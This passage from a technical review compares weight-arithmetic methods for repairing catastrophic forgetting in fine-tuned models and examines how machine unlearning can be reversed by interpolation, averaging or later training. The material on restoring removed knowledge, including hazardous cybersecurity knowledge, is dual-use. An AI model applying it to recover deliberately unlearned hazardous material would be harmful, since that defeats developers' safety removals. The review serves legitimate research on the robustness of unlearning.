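| Random change of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
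| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | – | – | 1.8 | 17.2 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error on the unwanted material. It removed the toxic texts by destroying the model's ability to write at all. The most informative comparison is with a random weight change of the same size. In CLIP, the random change and the subtraction both lowered ImageNet scores by 2.6 points, but the random change lowered scores on the tasks to forget by only 3.9 points, while the subtraction lowered them by 45.8. The forgetting therefore depended on the direction of the delta.

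GPT-2's fall from 48 toxic texts in a thousand to 8 doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to produce them, and Ilharco and colleagues did not test whether later training would bring the toxicity back. Plain subtraction also failed to reduce toxicity effectively in a newer model, Llama-2-7B, according to *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025). The paper attributes this to components that the toxic delta shares with the deltas of unrelated tasks, so that subtracting enough of it to reduce toxicity also harms reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers used seven other fine-tuned models to identify the shared components and subtracted only the rest of the toxic delta, which reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

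### Why subtraction removes too little or too much

Researchers call this kind of overlap weight entanglement. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, derive it from an approximation that holds for small weight changes:

new output for x ≈ old output for x + λ × (Δ · g(x))

Here x is an input, and g(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for that input. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Subtraction leaves the output for x unchanged only if Δ · g(x) is zero. Fine-tuning on the unwanted material makes this product large for that material, but nothing in the procedure makes it zero for other inputs. A variant of the method fine-tunes a linearised network, for which the approximation is exact. Shi and Wang point out that this does not remove the overlap.

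Ilharco and colleagues found that the deltas of different tasks are nearly at right angles. That helps explain why adding two deltas to one CLIP model preserved 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. Subtracting a delta cleanly requires a stronger condition, that the delta be at right angles to g(x) for every input on which the model's behaviour should be preserved.

An invented example shows how this produces both kinds of failure. Suppose the delta is (0.3, 0.1). An unwanted answer's lead over its closest rival depends on the two weights with strengths 3 and 1, and a useful answer's lead depends on them with strengths 1 and 2. Subtracting the delta once lowers the unwanted lead by 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the useful lead by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the leads start at 2 and 0.8, the useful answer disappears at λ = −1.6 and the unwanted one only at λ = −2, so no λ removes the unwanted answer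 alone. If the useful answer had started with a lead of 3, λ = −2.5 would have worked, so entanglement makes clean removal unreliable but not impossible.

Shi and Wang's experiments with image classifiers are consistent with this. They removed one whole category from each of three classifiers and compared the result with a model retrained without that category. A retrained model is the usual standard for judging unlearning, though retraining a large language model is rarely affordable. The retrained models misclassified every image of the removed category.

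| Data and network | Removed category misclassified after subtraction (%) | Accuracy on the other training images, retrained (%) | The same, after subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ViT | 97.9 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-110 | 25.3 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

On CIFAR-10, subtraction removed only a quarter of the category and still lowered accuracy elsewhere by seven points. On Tiny-ImageNet, subtracting more than a tenth of the delta badly damaged the classifier, so Shi and Wang subtracted only a tenth, which removed almost nothing. They report that subtraction always either removed too little or did too much damage, even after they tuned λ at length. On ImageNet-100, however, the same method nearly matched retraining. The ViT used there is a transformer and the only one of the three networks that Shi and Wang describe as pretrained.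 This may explain the better result, since the earlier work on PAINT also found that weight averaging suits transformers better than ResNets. But the three networks differ in data, design and training, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible.

Later methods subtract more selectively. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) operates on individual weights, and *Unmerge* (2026) describes a 2025 method that merges several weight changes and uses only the entries whose signs agree. The first paper calls task arithmetic underexplored for unlearning in language models. Most of the evidence on larger models comes from methods that unlearn by training.

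### Shrinking the delta of an unlearned model

Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on a forget set, the material to remove, and usually also to do well on a retain set of other material. As with other fine-tuning, shrinking the weight change moves the model back towards the original, which still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested models along the straight line from the weights of an original language model (λ = 0) to those of its unlearned version (λ = 1), for several unlearning methods. Models could behave much like the original for a large part of the line, and strong forgetting appeared only beyond a threshold. On MUSE, a benchmark whose forget sets are news articles and books, verbatim recall fell earlier than the ability to answer questions about the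 content.

Part of the sharpness may come from how forgetting is measured. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, Cheng and Amiri measure forgetting with a p-value from a statistical test, and a p-value can change by orders of magnitude when the answers change modestly. That does not explain the sequence on MUSE, where the measures are ordinary recall scores.

The two-parabola calculation from the previous section also predicts that unlearning starts slowly. The original model has learned the unwanted material, so it sits near the lowest point of the loss on that material, and unlearning pushes the loss up from there. The calculation therefore treats deliberate forgetting as damage, and scaling the weight change by λ preserves a share λ² of it, or 81% at λ = 0.9. Because damage fades quickly as the weight change shrinks, interpolation is good at repairing a model but also quickly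 weakens unlearning. The estimate is rough, because unlearning can push the loss well beyond the region where a parabola fits.

The sequence that Cheng and Amiri observed implies that, as λ falls from 1, a model should regain the ability to answer questions about the removed text before it can recite the text. A developer who shrank the weight change and checked only for recitation could wrongly conclude that the unlearning had survived.

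Shi and Wang also tested the straight line, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and three unlearning methods. With all three, the unlearned end (λ = 1) matched the retrained model best, whereas ordinary fine-tuning often has a best point somewhere in the middle. They did find better models by training a curved path between the two ends, which on average halved the remaining gap to the retrained model across seven unlearning methods. This repair needs further training and part of the original data as well as the weights.

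Averaging undoes unlearning when one of the averaged models still has the knowledge, but not necessarily otherwise. Cheng and Amiri averaged five models from a curve between two unlearned ones and tested the result on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Its accuracy was 21.5%, against 24.1% for a single unlearned model and 63.7% for the original. Both low scores are about what guessing among four options would give, so the difference means little. A more useful result is that the averaged model's unlearning held up better during later training on general text.

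They also found that models with similar scores can differ in privacy. Along another curve between two unlearned models, recall of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set barely changed, but a measure of how much the model reveals about which texts were in its training data varied between −100 and +100. Averaged unlearned models therefore need a separate privacy test.

### How much remains after unlearning

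As with accidental forgetting, a low score on the forget set may mean that the model has lost the material or only that it no longer expresses it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks small enough to interpret. They trained the networks to recognise logical formulas made of several clauses, then removed one clause by gradient ascent, subtraction or distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one using only the permitted material.

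All three methods stopped the networks from recognising the clause, but subtraction hardly changed how the weights encoded it. On a scale where 0 is the same direction and 1 is a right angle, subtraction moved the weights by 0.004 in one group of neurons and 0.017 in the other, while distillation moved both groups by about 1. When Kodama and colleagues later trained the networks on only the other clauses, the removed clause came back in 83% of the runs after subtraction, 46% after gradient ascent and none after distillation. During this training the weights moved almost exactly along the line of the original erasure, which is evidence against random drift as the cause. These are toy networks, and Kodama and colleagues leave open how far the result applies to large models.

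Large models show the same weakness. According to *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning in language models, and does so more when the new data overlap with the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this more to similar sentence structure than to similar topics. A fair test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed material and then given the same later training, since a model may also learn or guess a fact afresh. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities.

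Some removed knowledge is accessible without further training. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. The unlearned model answered 25% of the removed science questions it had got wrong correctly in every other order of the options, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect is not universal. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that unlearning may make a model express some knowledge only rarely, without changing what it would say when it does. That theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.

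Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, ran the broadest comparison. They asked whether the removed material came back after brief further training, and whether unlearning had also ruined the rest of the model. After a single removal request, the language model Yi-6B lost only a few points on other material, and the removed material largely came back. Repeated requests gave more varied results:

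| Unlearning of Yi-6B | Removed material: original, unlearned, after further training (%) | Other material: the same three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, gentle | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 |
| Selective changes, further training on retained data | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9, 58.3 |
| Selective changes, further training on unrelated data | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 |

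Gentle and aggressive gradient ascent both produced a model that looked ruined, but only aggressive ascent did permanent harm. Accuracy was a poor way to tell the two apart. A much better way was to measure how far the model's internal activity had moved, which was about 12 after gentle ascent and 133 after aggressive ascent.

The selective method, which changed only the most influential weights, came closest to lasting removal in a working model. Xu and colleagues call the removal "seemingly" irreversible, and that caution is right because the further training in the last two rows did not include the removed material, unlike in the first two rows. The method also lowered scores on other material by 10 to 14 points, and the model kept more than a third of its accuracy on the removed material.

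Small weight changes do not necessarily restore unlearned knowledge. In one collapsed version of Yi-6B, accuracy on the removed material was zero. It stayed at zero when the weights were rounded to four bits and never rose above 0.03% when the prompt was changed, but further training returned it to 78.2%. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding did restore removed knowledge, so the outcome probably depends on how much unlearning has changed the model. Their result is also only weak evidence that shrinking would leave the knowledge removed, because rounding moves each weight up or down regardless of its value before unlearning, while shrinking moves every weight directly back towards that value.

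*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), by contrast, reports a success. The method JensUn++ removed facts from a Llama model with three billion weights, and those facts did not resurface after harmless further training or while the model unlearned more topics.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, argue that tests of a model's outputs miss what remains in its weights. They measure how slowly the model relearns the removed data by summing its excess error over the steps of retraining, and they designed an unlearning method to make this sum large. But in the artificial-grammar experiment described earlier, relearning slowed even though the ability survived. A method designed to slow relearning may therefore hinder access to the knowledge without removing it.

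### Accidental damage and deliberate removal

All these experiments test whether the unlearned weights still contain the removed material. As with accidental forgetting, this matters little for a repair that shrinks the delta. The model that aggressive gradient ascent permanently damaged would recover everything at λ = 0, including what its developer wanted removed. Even if the unlearned weights retain none of the knowledge, averaging them with a model that still has it can bring it back.

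Suppose two developers start from the same base model and end with identical fine-tuned weights, but one removed an ability on purpose and the other lost it by accident. A repair that uses only the base and fine-tuned weights must give both developers the same model. Arithmetic on the weight change therefore cannot distinguish deliberate removal from accidental damage, and if the change includes unlearning, the repair may undo it. Restoring behaviour regardless of why it was lost is useful when ordinary fine-tuning has weakened a chat model's refusals, because the base weights are then those of the original chat model, which has the behaviour the developer wants back.

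The logic holds for any repair that works from the weights alone, but it shows only that the repair may undo unlearning. A method that deletes most entries of the delta, or only certain directions, might happen to keep the ones responsible for the unlearning. This isn't guaranteed, and the same method could undo unlearning in another model.

A developer who still has questions about the removed material can reject any λ at which the model answers them. But if the model forgets the material only above a high threshold, the acceptable values of λ may be so close to 1 that shrinking the weight change restores very little of the lost capability. The developer may also have deleted the material needed for this check, particularly if it was removed from the model for privacy.

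This reasoning has only limited direct support. Cheng and Amiri, and separately Shi and Wang, interpolated between an original model and an unlearned one, and in both cases forgetting weakened as the weights moved back toward the original. Neither study shrank a weight change that combined unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning, where the two changes could reinforce or partly cancel each other.

### The order of unlearning, fine-tuning and repair

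Whether a repair shrinks the unlearning depends on the order of the steps and on the checkpoint that serves as the base. Let O be the original weights, which contain the unwanted material, F the change from ordinary fine-tuning, and U the change from unlearning:

| Order of steps | Base for the repair | Repaired weights | Share of U kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn, fine-tune, repair | unlearned model | O + U + λF | all |
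| Unlearn, fine-tune, repair | original model | O + λ(U + F) | λ |
| Fine-tune, unlearn, repair | original model | O + λ(F + U) | λ |
| Fine-tune, unlearn, repair | fine-tuned model | O + F + λU | λ |
| Fine-tune, repair, unlearn | original model | O + λF + U | all |

When unlearning comes before fine-tuning, shrinking the delta is safe only if the developer measures it from the unlearned model. Fine-tuning can accidentally reverse some of the unlearning, as it did in Kodama and colleagues' small networks, and shrinking this delta can help restore it. Suppose unlearning moves one important weight by −1.0 and fine-tuning moves it back by 0.4, leaving it at −0.6 relative to the original. Halving the delta from the unlearned model puts the weight at −0.8, which restores half of the lost unlearning. Halving the delta from the original model instead puts it at −0.3, which removes most of the unlearning.

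If a model is fine-tuned and then unlearned, shrinking its weight change from the original model shrinks the effects of both steps. Measuring the change from the fine-tuned model is no better for recovering base capabilities, because that change contains only the unlearning. Shrinking it might repair side effects of the unlearning, but it also undoes some of the forgetting.

The last order in the table avoids the conflict by repairing before unlearning. However, unlearning may damage abilities that the repair restored, and a second repair from the original base would bring the conflict back. A developer who has saved every checkpoint could try to get the same weights by arithmetic, shrinking F alone and adding the old U in full. But training produced that U with all of F in place, and it may work less well with only part of F, so the result needs the same tests as a newly unlearned model.

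All five rows assume that the original model knew the unwanted material. If the material instead came from the fine-tuning data, as a customer's private records might, shrinking F moves the weights towards those of a model that never saw it. Shrinking then serves both repair and unlearning, although a model partway between the fine-tuned and original weights still needs testing.

The hardest case is a released model that was made to unlearn something during post-training, and whose developer didn't publish the intermediate checkpoints. Someone who repairs the model by shrinking its weight change from the pretrained model also shrinks the unlearning, and may not know the unlearning was done.

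## Deleting most entries of the weight change (2023–2025)

Sparsification, unlike interpolation, keeps some entries of the delta in full and deletes the others. It spread through research on model merging, which adds the deltas of several fine-tuned models to one base model to combine their skills. In 2023 two teams working on merging found that a model still did its target task about as well after they deleted most of its delta. They described the deleted entries as redundant.

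The finding suggested a way to repair forgetting. If the target task doesn't need most of the changes, deleting them might remove the damage too. But the remaining entries may reproduce the fine-tuned model's failures as closely as its gains.

### Trimming and random dropping

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) kept the entries of each delta with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Keeping the top 20% gave about the same target scores as the whole delta, averaged over eleven fine-tuned models. This trimming is the first step of TIES, and the rest of the method resolves conflicts between models that moved the same weight in opposite directions. A single delta has no such conflicts, so only trimming and scaling remain, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) points out.

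DARE, short for "drop and rescale", ignores size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deleted each entry at random with probability p and multiplied the survivors by 1/(1 − p):

new entry = 0, with probability p

new entry = Δ / (1 − p), with probability 1 − p

With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 has nine chances in ten of becoming 0 and one chance in ten of becoming 0.02. The average outcome is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, the original value. The same holds for any p:

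average new entry = p × 0 + (1 − p) × Δ / (1 − p) = Δ

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, so its average output also stays the same. DARE could delete 90% of the delta from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code, with little loss of performance on tests of those skills.

The proof concerns an average over many random draws, while a developer uses only one. A single draw works because each output adds up many inputs, and the errors partly cancel. If n inputs contribute equally to a change in the output, the typical error of one draw, as a share of that change, is

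√( p / ((1 − p) × n) )

With 4,000 inputs, this is about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. With 100 inputs, it is 30% and almost 100% at the same values of p. Larger models have wider layers, which may be why they tolerate more deletion. At p = 0.99, Yu and colleagues found that a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still performed well, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed.

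DARE imitates the fine-tuned model, and a perfect imitation would have forgotten exactly as much, so DARE is not a way to recover lost capabilities. It even increases the delta's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by a factor of about √(1/(1 − p)), or 3.2 at p = 0.9.

Random deletion without rescaling shrinks the delta. Each entry becomes (1 − p) times its original value on average, so the result resembles interpolation with λ = 1 − p, plus noise. Yu and colleagues tried this on a mathematics model to show why rescaling matters. At p = 0.9, the cosine similarity between the new model's internal activations and the fine-tuned model's was about 0.68, compared with over 0.95 with rescaling. This lower similarity is a defect when merging models, but recovering base-model capabilities requires moving away from the fine-tuned model.

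Rescaling also works only when entries are deleted at random. When Yu and colleagues deleted the smallest 70% of the entries from a model with seven billion weights, it scored 46.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. When they also multiplied the remaining entries by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, it scored 0.4%. The largest entries account for a disproportionate share of the change. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% make up 58% of the change's total size, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the total nearly twice what it was before deletion.

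### When random dropping fails

DARE works only when the delta is small, as Yu and colleagues showed with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from a version of Code Llama. Code Llama is itself Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code-related data. Most entries of WizardCoder's delta are below 0.0002 when it is measured from Code Llama, but many exceed 0.01 when it is measured from Llama 2. Deleting a random 10% of the entries in this larger delta lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 63.4% to zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE is safe when the entries stay within about 0.002. A developer using DARE should therefore measure the delta from the checkpoint just before fine-tuning rather than from a distant ancestor.

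*DARE the Extreme* (2024) attributes the failures to a very large rescaling factor and to a delta whose mean and variance are high relative to the layer's inputs. In one test on BERT, an early and much smaller language model, deleting 99% of the delta lowered accuracy on classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 90% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Modified versions of DARE recovered much of this loss.

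This redundancy is limited to the delta. Deleting 10% of a mathematics model's weights, instead of 10% of its delta, lowered its GSM8K score from 64.2% to 0.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities that the base model already has. The comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion, because deleting 10% of the weights changes a model far more than deleting 90% of a small delta.

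### Redundancy without repair

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, tested whether deleting redundant entries of the weight change reduces forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, then used magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest entries, at increasing rates. At each rate they measured the target score and the average score on four general tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU (exam questions) and C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese). The target score held steady but forgetting stayed severe until they had deleted about 90% of the entries. Beyond 90%, forgetting eased and the target score fell.

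Abro and Tahir saw much the same with TIES and DARE. They applied both methods to Qwen3.5-4B after fine-tuning it on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The length in this table is relative to the full delta:

| Model | Length of delta | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Winogrande, target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 63.9 |
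| Fine-tuned | 1 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| TIES, largest 20% | 1.00 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| DARE, rescaled | 1.16 | 56.3 | 65.8 | 87.0 | 89.6 |
| TIES, fewer entries | 0.50 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Random dropping, not rescaled | 0.35 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 79.7 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 85.7 |

At their usual settings, TIES and DARE left the fine-tuned model almost exactly as it was, including its lost capabilities. When Abro and Tahir kept only enough of the largest entries to give a delta half as long, the mathematics and science scores recovered fully, but only 16% of the gain on the target task remained. Interpolation to the same length kept 84% of that gain and reversed most of the damage. Random dropping without rescaling kept 61% of the gain, although it left a shorter delta than the other two methods.

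A second comparison, on Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on MedQA, is less informative. The shortened TIES delta kept the whole medical gain, but GSM8K was the only test classed as damaged in this comparison. In the same study's main results, the GSM8K score fell by only 1.6 points, less than the study's three-point threshold for damage.

Two of the lengths in the table are odd. Abro and Tahir state that they used DARE with p = 0.5, which should make the delta 1.41 times as long, but the reported 1.155 matches p = 0.25. They attribute the difference to chance, but chance cannot shift a sum over billions of entries that far, and both models show the same figure. For TIES, the largest fifth of the entries would have a length of about 0.81 if the entries followed a bell curve, but the table gives 1.00. Either the trimming did not run as described, or fine-tuning had hardly changed the other four fifths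 of the weights.

### Favouring changes to large weights

Huang and colleagues proposed a different way to choose the entries, called FAPM (forgetting-aware pruning metric). They reasoned that a change is more likely to cause forgetting if it is large relative to the weight it alters. Their score for each entry rewards large changes and subtracts a penalty for large relative changes:

score = |Δ| − mean|W| × |Δ| / |W|

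Here W is the base weight, the vertical bars mean size without the sign, and the mean covers one weight matrix. FAPM keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the entries in each matrix and deletes the rest. The formula simplifies to

score = |Δ| × (1 − mean|W| / |W|)

The bracketed term is positive only if the weight is larger than average, so FAPM favours changes to weights that were already large. For smaller weights the score is negative, and larger changes lower it further.

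Take four weights of 2.0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with an average of 0.9, and suppose a developer keeps half of the changes:

| Entry | W | Δ | Change relative to W | Bracket | FAPM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.025 | 1.25% | 0.55 | 0.01375 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 30% | −8 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2% | −0.8 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Magnitude pruning keeps entries 1 and 2, which have the largest changes, while FAPM keeps entries 1 and 4. FAPM gives entry 2 the lowest score because fine-tuning changed that small weight by 30%.

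Huang and colleagues expect FAPM to keep most of the large changes and replace only a few, but its formula seems to reject more than that. If the weights follow a bell curve, only about 42% of them are larger than average in absolute value. If the size of a change also doesn't depend on the size of the weight, FAPM rejects more than half of the largest changes.

The reasoning behind the score is also open to doubt, because adding 0.03 to a weight changes a layer's output by 0.03 times the input, whether the weight was 0.1 or 2.0. But some evidence supports it. When Huang and colleagues kept the changes that were largest relative to their weights, the models forgot more than after magnitude pruning at every deletion rate from 50% to 90%.

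Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, lowered its general average from 62.0% to 14.0%. FAPM brought the average back to 62.4% without lowering the RTE score. This table shows four of the eight target tasks. Both repairs delete 90% of the delta, and the base model's general average is 62.0% for every task.

| Target task | General average: fine-tuned, magnitude pruning, FAPM (%) | Target score: base, fine-tuned, magnitude pruning, FAPM (%) |
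|---|---|---|
| RTE | 14.0, 46.5, 62.4 | 81.9, 89.0, 90.1, 89.7 |
| WikiQA | 12.4, 12.9, 62.9 | 91.3, 96.6, 96.4, 96.4 |
| Winogrande | 17.1, 57.7, 61.8 | 51.9, 82.0, 82.8, 82.4 |
| MedQA | 45.0, 41.9, 61.7 | 55.2, 63.6, 63.3, 64.3 |

Averaged over all eight tasks, FAPM cost the target score 0.2 points and left the general scores 0.2 points below the base model's.

FAPM's advantage over magnitude pruning is less certain, because the paper contains two incompatible sets of results for magnitude pruning. In the comparison of absolute and relative changes, magnitude pruning at 90% gives general averages of 61.8% for Winogrande and 62.1% for WikiQA. The table above has 57.7% and 12.9% for the same model, tasks and rate. If the higher figures are correct, magnitude pruning at 90% already repairs the model, and FAPM adds almost nothing.

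Huang and colleagues also found that the right deletion rate depends on the fine-tuning method. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA on SQuAD, a reading test. Deleting only the lowest-scoring 3% of entries raised the general average from 59.5% to 62.0%, while the target score fell from 64.8% to 64.4%. Deleting 90% lowered the target score to 45.6%, most of the way back to the base model's 37.1%. They suspect that LoRA deltas contain little redundancy because two small matrices generate every entry. The 3% result is some of the best support for FAPM's reasoning, since the lowest-scoring entries are large changes to small weights.

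### A retest with the opposite result

Abro and Tahir tested FAPM on their 14 fine-tuned models, again deleting 90% of the delta, and found that it in effect undid the fine-tuning. It repaired 86.9% of the damage, but the share of the gains preserved on other tests was −6.2%, so the repaired models did slightly worse than the base on tests that fine-tuning had improved. Task retention was 77.8%, while reverting to the base model would have given about 78%. On Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning had raised the WikiQA score from 49.7% to 96.5%, and FAPM returned it to 49.9%. The target score ended within three points of the base model's for all 14 models, and within one point for 12 of them.

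The preserved figure doesn't contradict the original paper. Huang and colleagues did not measure gains outside the target task, and their fine-tuned models did so badly on the general tests that there was little to preserve. The target scores do conflict. Winogrande shows this most clearly, because the two Llama models started from almost the same score and gained about the same amount:

| Study and model | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | After FAPM (%) |
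|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 51.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Abro and Tahir, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.1 | 84.4 | 51.8 |

The main training settings cannot explain the difference. Both teams trained all the weights for three epochs (passes through the data) with the same learning rate, batch size and type of optimiser, and both deleted 90% of the delta.

Model size may explain part of the difference. Abro and Tahir used models with three and four billion weights, while Huang and colleagues used seven and eight billion, and the DARE results suggest that smaller models tolerate less deletion. But a factor of about two in size seems too small to turn a full success into a full reversal, unless a 90% deletion rate is just past the point where the target score collapses. Abro and Tahir also used the published rate without searching for a better one, and the LoRA experiment shows that this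 rate can be much too high for some deltas.

The deltas themselves may also have differed. In Huang and colleagues' study, training on RTE lowered general ability by 48 points, while the largest average loss in Abro and Tahir's study was 7.6 points, on a different set of tests. Because the settings were similar, this gap suggests that Huang and colleagues' training changed the models more, or in a different way.

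Rounding is another possible explanation. Abro and Tahir trained in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a model stores its weights in this format, a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight is rounded away, so small changes remain mostly on small weights. FAPM gives those changes negative scores, which rank them below unchanged weights, which score zero. FAPM would then delete nearly all the changes from fine-tuning. Rounding would also explain why the largest fifth of the entries appeared to hold the whole length of the delta. This is only a guess, and the first team may have used the same format, but counting the zeros in the saved deltas would test it.

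A mistake in either team's code could also explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues have published their code, so someone could run it on the smaller models at several deletion rates. For now, developers who apply FAPM should check the model's score on the target task immediately afterwards, as well as the scores that fine-tuning lowered.

### Adjusting the entries that remain

FAPM and TIES leave the entries they keep unchanged. *Model Tailor* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the remaining entries to compensate for the deleted ones. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal, and fine-tuning raised their weights by 0.02 and 0.03. Deleting the first change and increasing the second to 0.05 leaves the layer's output the same. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the compensation is partial.

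Model Tailor keeps about 10% of the entries. It chooses them by combining the size of each change with an estimate of how much the target loss would rise if that weight went back to its base value:

estimated rise = Δ² / (2 × [H⁻¹]ₘₘ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is the entry for weight m on the diagonal of its inverse. This entry is large when other weights can easily compensate, which makes the estimated rise in loss small. Model Tailor also uses H⁻¹ to adjust the surviving weights. Unlike the other methods in this section, it needs some examples from the target task, because it estimates H from the inputs to each layer.

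Zhu and colleagues tested it on two models that answer questions about images, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, after fine-tuning them to write captions for a photo collection called Flickr30k. They compared it with DARE and with grafting, which learns which entries to keep by training on the target task. All three methods kept about 10% of the entries. The percentages below come from the average score on eight original tests and the captioning score:

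| Method | InstructBLIP: damage healed | InstructBLIP: target gain kept | LLaVA-1.5: damage healed | LLaVA-1.5: target gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 9% | 97% | 90% | 30% |
| Grafting | 43% | 79% | 67% | 74% |
| Model Tailor | 93% | 61% | 51% | 98% |

On InstructBLIP, DARE kept nearly all of the gain and nearly all of the damage from fine-tuning, as its proof implies. On LLaVA-1.5, it returned the model most of the way to the base. That result looks more like dropping entries without rescaling the rest, although Zhu and colleagues describe the rescaled version.

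Model Tailor gave the best balance by the paper's measure, but it favoured the old abilities on InstructBLIP and the new task on LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP kept 99% of its original performance and 93% of its fine-tuned performance on the new task, while LLaVA-1.5 kept 92% and 98%. The figures in the paper's summary are about 99% and 97%, which neither model reached together in these two experiments. Adjusting the surviving weights helped modestly. On InstructBLIP it raised the average on the original tests from 90.8 to 92.9 and the captioning score from 93.2 to 94.4, so most of the repair came from the choice of entries.

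## Restoring safety, diversity and general skill in language models (2023–2025)

While some researchers were deleting entries of the delta, others applied plain interpolation to language models. They wanted to recover scores on old tasks and also to reverse other effects of fine-tuning, which can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, less varied in its answers and less likely to say when it doesn't know something.

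### General skill after training on human preferences

After SFT, developers often train a chat model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a second model trained on human preferences (the reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike in SFT, nobody supplies the desired outputs. RLHF can also cause forgetting, which researchers call the *alignment tax* in this context.

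Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the alignment tax on a version of OpenLLaMA-3B that they had already fine-tuned on chat transcripts. In the main runs, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the model trained on that answer before the next round. Because each round is SFT on the model's own best answers, the results may also apply to ordinary SFT. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

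Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on distance from the base weights, LoRA, a moving average of the weights during training, and distillation, which penalises outputs that differ from the base model's. Every method reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat replay on two of the three kinds of test, even when the replayed pretraining text was four times as large as the RLHF data, though this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Averaging may not always have this advantage, since the earlier PAINT experiments on image models found roughly equal trade-offs for averaging, early stopping and weight penalties.

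The best amount of averaging differed between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and shrank the weight change in one block at a time. Shrinking it in the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on old tasks. They attribute this to early layers representing basic features of language, which all the tasks share.

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) builds on this by giving each of three blocks its own λ. The developer fixes the average of the three values and searches for the combination with the highest reward. If the average is 0.3, for example, the search could compare (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) with (0.5, 0.3, 0.1). Only the fixed average protects the old abilities, because the search doesn't test them. With six or nine blocks, the search found higher rewards but reading comprehension suffered, which suggests overfitting to the reward.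 HMA also needs prompts and a reward model in addition to the weights from before and after training.

Lin and colleagues applied HMA to two released chat models with about seven billion weights. The win rate is measured against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
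| The same, after HMA | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
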